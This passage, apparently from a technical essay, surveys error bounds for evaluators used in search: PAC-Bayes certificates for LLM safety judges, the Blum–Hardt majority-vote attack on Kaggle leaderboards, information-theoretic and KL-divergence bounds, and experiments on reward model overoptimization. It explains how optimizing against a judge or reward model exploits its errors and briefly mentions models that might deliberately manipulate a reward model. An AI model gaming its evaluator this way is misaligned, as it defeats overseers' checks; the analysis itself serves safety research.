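Pessimistic search requires an estimate of its evaluator's error, so bounds on evaluators matter more to it than bounds on the models that write the answers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bounded the error of safety judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Safety judges are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They adapted five judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four datasets.

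Standard LoRA gave vacuous bounds in every case, even on BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labeled examples. The LoRA updates there took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The simple formula gives even the shortest update a penalty of 0.96 before adding any training error.

Much shorter updates also gave useful bounds. The most compact method trains one to four numbers for each layer of the judge and stores a single scale for all of them, so the smallest update to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits. On BeaverTails, this method's certified error was between 0.169 and 0.226, and its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. The simple formula gives a penalty below 0.03 for updates this short on BeaverTails, so most of the certified error there comes from actual mistakes by the judges. On the smallest dataset, with 792 examples, the penalty is about 0.19 even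 for an 80-bit update.

The description length of the update affected the bounds more than the size of the judge did, which undercuts the calculation that gave a penalty of 620. Seven billion parameters are a problem only if training changes them in a way that has no short description.

### Networks that nobody compressed

Developers usually deploy the full network rather than a compressed stand-in, and a guarantee for the stand-in may not hold for the full network. Bazinet and colleagues show that the full network's error is at most the stand-in's error plus the share of inputs on which their answers differ. Measuring that share doesn't require labels.

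An image classifier had a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Its compressed stand-in had a certified error of 20.2%, and adding the disagreement between the two raised the bound for the full network to 35.1%. That bound is loose, but older bounds based on the size of the network's weights gave 3.8 × 10²¹% for the same classifier. The tightest bound, 17.4%, used a stand-in trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it needed no penalty for the search over networks.

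In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) calculated error bounds for the trained networks themselves rather than for modified stand-ins. They divided the space of images into 200 regions and tested 30 classifiers trained on ImageNet images, with up to 645 million parameters. With the best division, the bounds were between 30 and 46%, compared with test errors of 12 to 30%.

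These bounds cannot be valid for networks trained on the images used to calculate them. The penalty depends only on how the training images fall into the regions, so it is about 26.5 points for every network, however it was trained. A network that had memorized all 1.28 million training images and got every other image wrong would have a bound of 26.5% and a true error of 100%. The classifiers that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels came close to this. A valid bound must either account for the breadth of the search or use data that played no part in it.

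When labels are available, using separate data gives a much smaller penalty. For one finished network and 10,000 fresh examples, |F| is 1 and the penalty is 0.012. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this advantage over their own bound, which counts sets of features inside the network. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the measured loss was 7.4 bits per token (a word or part of a word), and their bound was 14.9 bits, slightly better than the 15.6 bits of a random guess. The penalty for the number of feature sets accounted for 7 bits of the bound. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would have added less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal defend their looser bound as an explanation of why the model does well on new text.

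So the first objection does not hold for all deep networks. A developer can often get a useful bound on average error by compressing the network if labeled data are scarce, or by testing it on fresh data if they are not.

### From average error to the error of the winner

Training selects an evaluator from a set of networks, and the search then uses that evaluator to select an answer. The bounds above account for the first selection, but the pessimism penalty has to account for the second.

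A judge with a certified error of 0.17 could be right about 83% of answers and completely wrong about the rest, so its error on any particular answer could be as large as 1. The certificate doesn't provide a σ for individual answers or guarantee that large errors are rare among the high-scoring answers that a search selects.

The search also changes the population of answers. Lamb and colleagues assume that the model writing the answers, its sampling settings, its instructions and the users' prompts all stay the same after certification. If a developer then keeps only the answer the judge scores highest out of a thousand, or trains the model to raise the judge's scores, the answers come from a different population and the certificate no longer applies. The developer could label a sample of the new answers and calculate another bound, but would have to do so again each time the search became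 stronger.

Zhu and colleagues' certificates have the same limit. When they tested each student on the other three tasks, using labeled problems from the new task, every certified accuracy on database queries was below 13%. A certificate from one population provides very little evidence about another, even when the network is the same and the checking program is reliable.

This problem is hard to avoid in reinforcement learning because the model's behavior helps determine which situations it meets. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical applications violate two assumptions of the basic PAC-Bayes bound, that losses are bounded and that examples are drawn independently from one population. Extensions of the theory allow unbounded losses, but the penalty then depends on how much the results vary.

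A bound can still guide a search if each option has its own penalty. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech. They used a language model to define a fixed distribution P over prompts, so long and unusual prompts had larger penalties. A search for accuracy alone found a 30-word question with a training error of 8.7%, a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 1.63. A search that minimized the bound found "Is this hate speech?", which had a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%) and a bound of 0.47.

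The comparison somewhat favors the second prompt, because the search had tried it on more examples. Assuming 160 examples for both, the bounds would be 0.95 and 0.47. A three-point difference in test error on one small dataset is also weak evidence, but the penalty did change which prompt won. Madras and colleagues bounded a prompt's average error over many comments, so a search for one comment that the classifier gets wrong would need a different penalty.

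### A penalty for each option

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021), Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang gave a suitable penalty for linear models. Their learner has a fixed record of past decisions and their results, and cannot try anything new. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task. It fits a linear model that predicts each action's future reward from d numerical features, subtracts a penalty from each prediction, and chooses the action with the highest result. It then uses those reduced values to do the same for the step before, and continues back to the first step.

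The penalty for an action with feature vector φ is

β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded decisions at that step. The square root measures how unfamiliar the action is. Suppose there are two features, and all 99 recorded actions have the first feature equal to 1 and the second equal to 0. Another action of the same kind has a penalty of 0.1β. An action with the two values reversed has a penalty of β, because the record contains no information about the second feature. An action with both features equal to 1 has a penalty only slightly above β. Its familiar half does not make up for the unfamiliar one.

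The multiplier β is proportional to the number of features, the number of steps and the square root of a logarithm. With that choice, the penalty is at least as large as the prediction error for every possible action in every situation at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The certificates for deep networks lack this guarantee. It covers whichever action the search picks, even from infinitely many, because β depends on the number of features and not on the number of actions. Jin, Yang and Wang also proved that the resulting plan falls short of the best possible one by at most twice the total penalty along the best plan's path. The learner therefore needs good data about what the best plan does, but not about every bad alternative.

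All of this depends on the linear model being right, meaning that rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next situation are linear functions of the d features the designer chose. An action that is harmful because of something no feature records can look entirely familiar and have a small penalty. This is the critic's case of options that are bad in ways nobody understands, and no value of β corrects for it.

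The theorem requires a fixed φ, so it does not apply to a deep network, whose learned features change during training. In practice, developers replace the square root with some measure of unfamiliarity and choose the multiplier by experiment. MOPO, a typical method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, trains several networks to predict an action's outcome, then subtracts from the reward a multiple of the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. Its designers tried several multiples and set the value separately for different tasks.

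Such a multiplier has to account for σ, the logarithm of the breadth, and any errors in the measure of unfamiliarity. Compression bounds don't provide it, and a developer can check it only by comparing the chosen options with their true values. If a multiplier works for one strength of search, the logarithmic rule implies that a much stronger search needs only a slightly larger one. This holds only if the measure of unfamiliarity is as accurate for the options the stronger search chooses as it was for those chosen before, which the theory for deep networks doesn't guarantee.

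## A leaderboard that submitters learn from

Even when a searcher can list every option it scored, the length of that list may be the wrong value for N. The 20-switch example showed this with an invented search, and machine-learning competitions provide a real one.

On Kaggle, the best-known host of such competitions, participants receive test examples without labels and submit their predictions. A public leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy on part of the test set, and participants can use that score to decide what to submit next. The evaluator here is the public part of the test set. The overestimate is a submission's public accuracy minus its accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

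### The majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb a leaderboard without learning anything about the subject of the competition. Suppose the leaderboard uses 10,000 yes-or-no labels, each set by a coin flip, so nobody can truly do better than 50%. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Fill in 1,000 submissions at random and see their scores.
2. Keep every submission that scored at least 50%. In each of the others, flip every answer, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
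3. For each test example, take the majority vote of the 1,000 resulting submissions, and submit those answers.

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low scorers. Flipping them instead raises the expected final score from about 57% to about 60%.

The scores of random submissions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the average score after the second step is 50.4%. Each vote is therefore right with a probability of only 50.4%, but each example gets 1,000 votes. On average 504 of them are right, with a standard deviation of 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

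The true accuracy of the final submission is still 50%. Blum and Hardt confirmed this with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final submission scored far above 50% on those 4,000 labels and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

With N = 1,000, the logarithmic rule gives an allowance of 1.9 points. That is enough for the best random submission, which scores 51.6% on average. The majority vote is only one more submission, but its score is 10 points too high.

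### Counting what the search could have submitted

The attacker builds the majority vote from the scores, so N has to count every submission in the reachable set. Once the random submissions are fixed, the final one depends only on whether each of the 1,000 scored at least 50%, so the reachable set contains at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ final submissions. The natural logarithm of that number is 693, and the rule gives 0.5 × √(2 × 693) = 18.6 points, which is more than the error of 10 points.

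The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of submissions, still with 10,000 labels. Allowances are in percentage points.

| Random submissions | Best single score | Allowance for the number scored | Majority-vote score | Allowance for the reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 1.1 | 51.0% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 51.3% | 1.5 | 53.2% | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 1.9 | 60.0% | 18.6 |
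| 10,000 | 51.9% | 2.1 | 78.8% | 58.9 |

The logarithmic rule is still correct in the last column, but the penalty no longer grows slowly. Each reply can double the reachable set, so the logarithm of breadth is proportional to the number of replies, and the penalty is proportional to the square root of that number. A thousand times as many replies requires a penalty 32 times as large. By about 7,200 replies the penalty reaches 50 points, the largest overestimate possible when the true accuracy is 50%, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

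The corrected allowance is a little less than twice the actual error until the scores get close to 100%, so the count is not extremely pessimistic. The search scored 1,001 submissions, but the rule gives the observed error of 10 points only with an effective breadth, N, of about 10⁸⁶. GEPA also learned from its scores, which may help explain why its overstatement was larger than a pool of 91 programs would produce.

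In general, the largest error over k questions about a data set of n examples grows like √(ln k / n) if the questions are chosen in advance, but it can grow like √(k/n) if they may depend on earlier answers. Adam Smith (2017) surveys these results in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The majority-vote attack reaches the √(k/n) rate even though it uses the scores only once, after all the random submissions are in.

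A real leaderboard shows a number instead of a yes or no. A score on 10,000 labels has 10,001 possible values, so an organizer who doesn't know how participants use their scores has to allow for 10,001¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 replies. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) uses this count to prove a limit on what any attack can achieve. In the coin-flip example, the count would give an allowance of 68 points, which is too large to rule out any score.

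The extra digits help some attackers more than others. Giving more weight to submissions whose scores are further from 50% raises the majority vote's score only from 60% to about 62%. But Feldman and colleagues also describe older mathematical results showing that an attacker with exact scores can identify every yes-or-no label in a large test set using fewer submissions than there are labels. If a reply can have unlimited digits, a single question may be enough, and Smith gives an example in which the answer encodes the whole data set in its later digits.

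### Bias and information

Counting replies assumes that submitters make full use of each one. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound that depends instead on how much the errors influence the choice.

Let I be the *mutual information*, in nats, between the search's choice and the errors of all the options. It measures how much knowing the errors would help someone predict which option the search will pick. If every option's overestimate is light-tailed with scale σ, then

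average overestimate of the chosen option ≤ σ√(2I)

The proof is short.

1. Let Δ be the average overestimate of one option in just those cases where the search picks it. Over all cases, the option's average overestimate is zero. Moving the average of a light-tailed error from zero to Δ requires a change in its distribution with a KL divergence of at least Δ²/2σ².
2. I is the average KL divergence between the errors' distribution once the choice is known and their ordinary distribution. It is therefore at least the average of Δ²/2σ², with each option weighted by how often the search picks it.
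3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. So the square of the average overestimate is at most 2σ²I, and taking the square root gives the bound.

For a plain maximum, this is the logarithmic rule. If N equally good options have independent errors with the same distribution, each is equally likely to win, and the errors completely determine the winner. Then I = ln N, and the bound is σ√(2 ln N). For any choice among N options, I is at most ln N, but it can be much smaller.

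Suppose there are 1,000 options, for which the ordinary rule gives 3.72σ. If the searcher picks at random from the 100 highest scores, I falls to ln 10 and the bound to 2.15σ. If one option wins 99% of the time and the other 999 share the remaining 1% equally, the bound is 0.5σ, because the errors rarely change the outcome. If the searcher chooses with one data set and scores the choice on an independent one, I and the bias are both zero.

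The theorem also covers searches in which each step can depend on earlier replies. Russo and Zou show that the information the final choice carries about the errors is at most the sum of the information each reply adds. A yes-or-no reply adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so 1,000 replies add at most 693 nats, and the bound for the leaderboard attack is again 18.6 points.

So e to the power of I is a safe value for effective breadth, although it can be too high. Russo and Zou give an example in which one option's error determines which of the other options the searcher picks. If the errors are independent, the chosen option has no bias, even though the choice carries a lot of information about the errors.

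In practice, I is hard to measure because it depends on what the search would have chosen if the errors had been different, which a single run can't show. A developer can estimate I by repeating the search on resampled data, or bound it by limiting the replies. The theorem also limits only the average overestimate. Smith notes that mutual information alone gives much weaker guarantees about rare large errors than a count of the possible outcomes does.

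### Little overfitting on Kaggle

If 1,000 replies can produce an error of 10 points, popular leaderboards should be badly inflated. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for this inflation in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle scores every submission on both a public and a private part of the test set, but reveals the private scores only after the competition ends. The gap between the two scores therefore estimates how far participants fitted their submissions to the public part.

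They found very little inflation. The table lists the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, with the two allowances calculated as before. The last column assumes that one searcher made all the submissions and used one yes-or-no reply from each.

| Competition | Submissions | Public test examples | Allowance for the number scored | Allowance for the reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 0.5 | 22 |
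| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 0.9 | 38 |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 4.0 | 163 |
| Product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 0.3 | 6 |

Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private accuracy matched closely in the voting and product-image competitions. Public accuracy was about one point too high in the insurance competition and slightly too low in the speech competition. So the allowance based on the number of submissions was roughly right, even though that is the wrong count in principle, and the allowance based on the corrected count was far too large.

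Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had much larger average gaps. Three of these had very small test sets, and a fourth had a test set drawn from only seven people. In the fifth, the public and private examples did not come from the same population. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports large gaps, including one in a brain-tumor competition whose public and private scores differed so much that the two sets of examples were probably not comparable.

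Some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues compared the gaps with those expected if each submission had its own random split of the test set. Large gaps were more common than this model predicts, especially among the top submissions. The model is too simple to show conclusively whether overfitting occurred, because many submissions resemble one another and all of them are scored on the same split. With test sets this large, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

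### Why ordinary submitters use less information

The attacker's submissions differ only by luck, so the final one is entirely a product of luck, whereas ordinary participants submit models that differ in quality. A model that is clearly better than the previous one would score higher on almost any test set, so the decision to keep it reveals little about the errors in this particular test set. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in these competitions it was easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially.

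Participants also ignore most of the information in a score. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best learns very little from submissions that fail. The attacker uses each of those submissions as a vote.

Dividing the search among many people also reduces the allowance needed. In one Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt studied, 200 teams made 1,785 successful submissions, or about nine each. If each team had learned only from yes-or-no replies to its own submissions, the reachable set would have contained about 100,000 submissions, requiring an allowance of 4.8σ. A single attacker making all 1,785 submissions would require an allowance of 50σ. Real teams learn from one another, so 4.8σ is too low, but they don't pool every reply as the attacker does. Their models also tend to make the same mistakes,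 as Blum and Hardt found among the top 50 submissions, which further reduces the effective breadth.

A leaderboard is also harder to exploit when each question has more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that when the attacker knows nothing about the labels, the number of submissions needed for a given overestimate grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, starting from a good existing model. Their best attack raised the score by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions, while the coin-flip attack gains 10 points with the same ratio of submissions to labels. Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

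Kaggle participants have little reason to exploit the public leaderboard, because the private scores decide the prizes. A system trained only to raise the public score would lack this deterrent, so the Kaggle results are better evidence of how people behave in competitions than of how safe it is to optimize against a fixed test set.

In a newer study of automated search, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 30 Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours. The agents wrote and revised programs, and the system used the programs' scores on a fixed set of examples, whose labels the agents could not see, to choose which ones to develop further. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents' average position on the human leaderboard rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th. Choosing the final program by its score on the examples used in the search worked almost as well as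 choosing it by its score on examples the search had not used.

When the agents instead split the data and reported scores themselves, their results stopped improving after 24 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to lucky splits and faulty scoring code rather than overfitting to a fixed test set. They warn that such overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

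### Limiting what each reply reveals

Because participants can't learn from scores they haven't seen, a private test set protects the final ranking, but it doesn't make the public leaderboard accurate. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit and rounds the scores it publishes, but when Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, it typically rounded them to the nearest 0.00001. They prove that the attack still works when rounding is as coarse as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels.

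Their alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the Ladder repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions the participant makes. A list of when those changes happened and what the new scores were is enough to describe everything the participant has learned.

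By Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 submissions to 10,000 labels can then lead to at most 2³⁵⁸ different submissions, and a million can lead to at most 2⁵⁷⁸. The allowances are 11 and 14 points, plus up to 5 for the margin. For 1,000 submissions, this is little better than the 18.6 points for 1,000 yes-or-no replies, but going from 1,000 submissions to a million adds only about 3 points. The logarithm of the reachable set's size now grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the logarithmic rule again gives a slowly growing penalty.

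The Ladder did better than this guarantee in practice. Blum and Hardt ran an adapted attack against a version that sets its own margin, and the error was no larger than the luckiest of the random submissions would produce. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so among 1,000 random submissions, only about seven would beat all earlier ones even with no margin. On the real submissions from the competition with 200 teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method.

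*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack on the Ladder in which a participant adds one feature at a time to a simple model and keeps whichever feature produced the last published improvement. Repeating this builds a model that fits the leaderboard's data closely by chance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a participant with unlimited accounts can defeat the Ladder by using a new account for each submission, since each account starts without a previous best. The paper also calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point would take about a million test examples, more than most competitions have.

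Another defense is to add random noise to every reply. The noise hides the small differences between submissions that the attacker needs, but large differences remain visible. In the coin-flip example, suppose each published score includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the sampling errors are also normal, Russo and Zou's formula gives at most 0.016 nats per reply, or 16 nats for 1,000 replies, and the bound on the average overestimate falls from 18.6 points to 2.8. But every honest participant also gets a score that is typically off by a few points. With the best amount of noise, the error grows like the fourth root of the number of replies instead of the square root.

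Fresh data would remove the bias here too, as it did in the self-improvement loops. For a search that keeps learning from its scores, Smith describes splitting the data into a separate part for every question. The parts quickly become small as the number of questions grows. Splitting the 10,000 labels among 1,000 questions would leave only 10 for each.

All of these defenses depend on an organizer who controls what the searcher sees. A developer training a language model against a reward model usually gives the search every score in full, often for millions of answers. A gradient-based search also receives far more than one number at each step.

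## One reward model optimized by sampling and by reinforcement learning

The second objection to the logarithmic rule is that a developer who trains a language model by reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the submission count available to a leaderboard organizer. Training produces a new policy, a version of the model that is more likely to write answers that score well on a reward model.

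The breadth of a best-of-N search can be counted. The developer draws N answers from the *base policy*, the language model before any selection or further training, and keeps the one with the highest score. Optimizing the same reward model by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning shows whether one measure of breadth can cover both methods.

Counting every answer the trained policy could write doesn't help. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰⁰ answers of 200 tokens, and covering them all would require an allowance of 66σ, even though almost all of them are gibberish that neither policy would ever write.

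### KL divergence in place of a count

The usual substitute is the KL divergence between the two policies, which also appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds. The developer estimates it by sampling answers from the new policy, dividing each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. For example, if the new policy always gives one particular answer that the base policy gives once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence is about 10 nats.

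For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula.

1. Let u be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer. For an answer drawn from the base policy, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability uᴺ. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N·uᴺ⁻¹.
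3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, ln N + (N − 1) ln u. For the best of N draws, ln u averages −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The best of 1,000 answers is thus 5.9 nats from the base policy, and doubling the number of draws adds about 0.7 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer makes. The formula is accurate when the draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. For 1,000 draws from a model that gives no answer a probability above one in a billion, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 0.002 nats.

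### The change-of-measure bound

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows, for rewards in general, that KL divergence can replace ln N in the logarithmic rule. This proof also needs light tails, but the original proof fixed the options and treated the evaluator's errors as random, whereas here the reward model is fixed and the base policy's answer is random. Let X be an answer's overestimate minus the base policy's average overestimate. The proof assumes that exp(sX), averaged over the base policy's answers, is at most exp(s²σ²/2) for every s.

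1. The base policy's average of exp(sX) can be rewritten as an average over the new policy's answers, with each answer weighted by its base probability divided by its new probability. This is the change of measure.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of the average in step 1 is therefore at least s·E[X] − KL, where E[X] is the new policy's average of X.
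3. By the light-tail assumption, the same logarithm is at most s²σ²/2. Hence E[X] ≤ KL/s + sσ²/2.
4. The best choice of s is √(2 KL)/σ, which gives E[X] ≤ σ√(2 KL).

For the best of 1,000 answers, the bound is 3.4σ, slightly tighter than the 3.7σ ceiling from counting draws. A policy with a KL divergence of 50 nats needs an allowance of 10σ, the same as a search over e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) listed options. This formally answers the second objection, because a generative policy has a safe effective breadth of e to the power of its KL divergence.

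The overestimate can be as large as the allowance. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that when scores are normally distributed under the base policy, the best policy for a given divergence raises the expected score by exactly σ√(2 KL). If those scores were pure error, the entire gain would be overestimate.

One advantage of the bound over the original rule is that the errors need not be accidental. Even if a reward model consistently overrated long answers, the bound would still hold as long as the base policy rarely wrote answers that the reward model overrated by much. This assumption is hard to check because, at 50 nats, it has to hold for answers that the base policy writes about once in 5 × 10²¹ attempts. Having people check a million of the base policy's answers would test the assumption only up to 14 nats.

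The allowance depends heavily on the shape of that tail. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term, c·KL, where c describes how heavy the tail is. If σ and c are both 1, the extra term raises the allowance at 50 nats from 10 to 60. With power-law tails, limiting KL does not cap the overestimate.

A common safeguard is to train a policy to maximize its average score minus λ·KL, where λ is a number the developers choose. Setting s = 1/λ in Step 3 shows that λ·KL is a pessimism penalty. Apart from a constant, the penalized score is a lower bound on the policy's average true value, provided the light-tail assumption holds with the right σ.

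The policy that maximizes the penalized score takes each answer's base probability, multiplies it by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to calculate how much true value is lost by using a flawed reward model. An answer that the reward model overrates by 2 points gets an extra factor of e⁴, or about 55, when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.1, the extra factor is nearly 500 million.

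### The 2022 experiments

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models, using both best-of-N and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

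With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the base policy's true score to zero, they fitted these curves:

- Best-of-N: true score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

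The first curve also shows how fast the pessimism penalty would have had to grow to offset the overestimate. The small reward models' scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so the overestimate was the sum of a term proportional to √KL and a term equal to β·KL. For best-of-N, the second term grows with log N rather than √(log N). That is still slow, but light-tailed errors with a fixed σ could not produce such growth indefinitely. The growth resembles Mroueh's bound for heavier tails, although results up to 10 nats can't establish what the tail looks like further out.

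Independent, normally distributed errors would not explain why the true score fell. If true values are also normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the measured gain, as in the self-improvement loops, so the true score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In those answers, features that had correlated with quality, such as length, no longer did.

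One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a reward-model score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was an answer about a tornado, with a reward-model score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about a pothole, with a true score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

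### Reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the true score and to reach the point where the score began to fall. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward-model scores instead of equal KL, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

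This is consistent with the change-of-measure bound, which is only an upper limit. A policy can move far from the base policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding to the overestimate. An allowance based on KL would therefore treat the reinforcement learning policy as a much broader search than a best-of-N policy that exploited the reward model equally.

In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the reward-model score that a policy reached at a given KL but did not measurably improve the true score at that KL. Its effect on the true score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested no models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

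Monteiro Paes and colleagues confirmed the difference in efficiency on two tasks, summarizing posts and responding safely to harmful requests. They used only samples from the base policy to estimate the highest reward any method could achieve at each KL. Best-of-N with up to 10,000 draws came close to this limit throughout. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. These results concern the score the methods optimized, not true value.

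DPO trains the policy directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether their summaries were better than human ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. Some models with loose KL limits performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

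The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the quadratic in d that they used for best-of-N fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more clearly than they support either formula.

Fresh labels should delay the decline. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, would add β·d·ln k to the true score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

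### How far the training comparisons reach

None of these curves gives a formula for how much training data a reward model needs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the true gain depends on the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, K, and the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, M.

In their mathematical model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ, and a random share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the average true gain over the base policy is at most

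σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the change-of-measure bound, applied to true values instead of errors. The part with M comes from counting the compared answers. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and choosing any other answer gains nothing on average because the data contain no information about it. Only about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the argument for the largest of N values applies to those answers.

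The bound is fairly tight. Aouad and colleagues describe a developer who picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their order. When K and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

Beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats, further optimization cannot increase the maximum true gain. Even if every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons support only 7.1 nats, 300,000 support 13.3, and 50 nats would take about 2.6 × 10²¹. The pessimism penalty for a stronger search may grow slowly, but the data needed to keep finding better answers grows exponentially with K. These figures overstate how much data real reward models need, because those models can use what they learn about one answer to judge others.

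The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the stand-in for true value. Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and tried many values of N. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true gain across those values.

The square-root-logarithmic fit, a + b√(ln M), relates this peak true gain to M, the number of training comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter models with error-free labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √M and 57.1% for one using M. Across all ten combinations of model size, label noise and optimization method, the square-root-logarithmic fit explained 94.7% to 99.2% of the variation.

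A formula using ln M without the square root did almost as well, explaining 99.0% in the first case. It was slightly better for the smallest models with noisy labels, while tests favored the square root for the two larger sizes with error-free labels. So the experiments clearly show diminishing returns to more data, but provide weaker evidence for the square root.

This fit doesn't confirm the logarithmic rule, although the formulas look similar, because M is the amount of training data rather than the breadth of a search, and the peak true gain is not an overestimate. A developer could use the result to decide how many comparisons to collect, but not to calculate a pessimism penalty.

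The evidence on reinforcement learning is also indirect. Aouad and colleagues approximated its ideal result by giving more weight to the high-scoring answers among the 8,192 they had drawn, without training any policies. Reweighting that many answers can't move a policy more than 9 nats, so the experiment doesn't test the formula at 50 nats. Within the 9-nat range, the formula fit even though the true scores were not normally distributed.

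### Where the measures of breadth disagree

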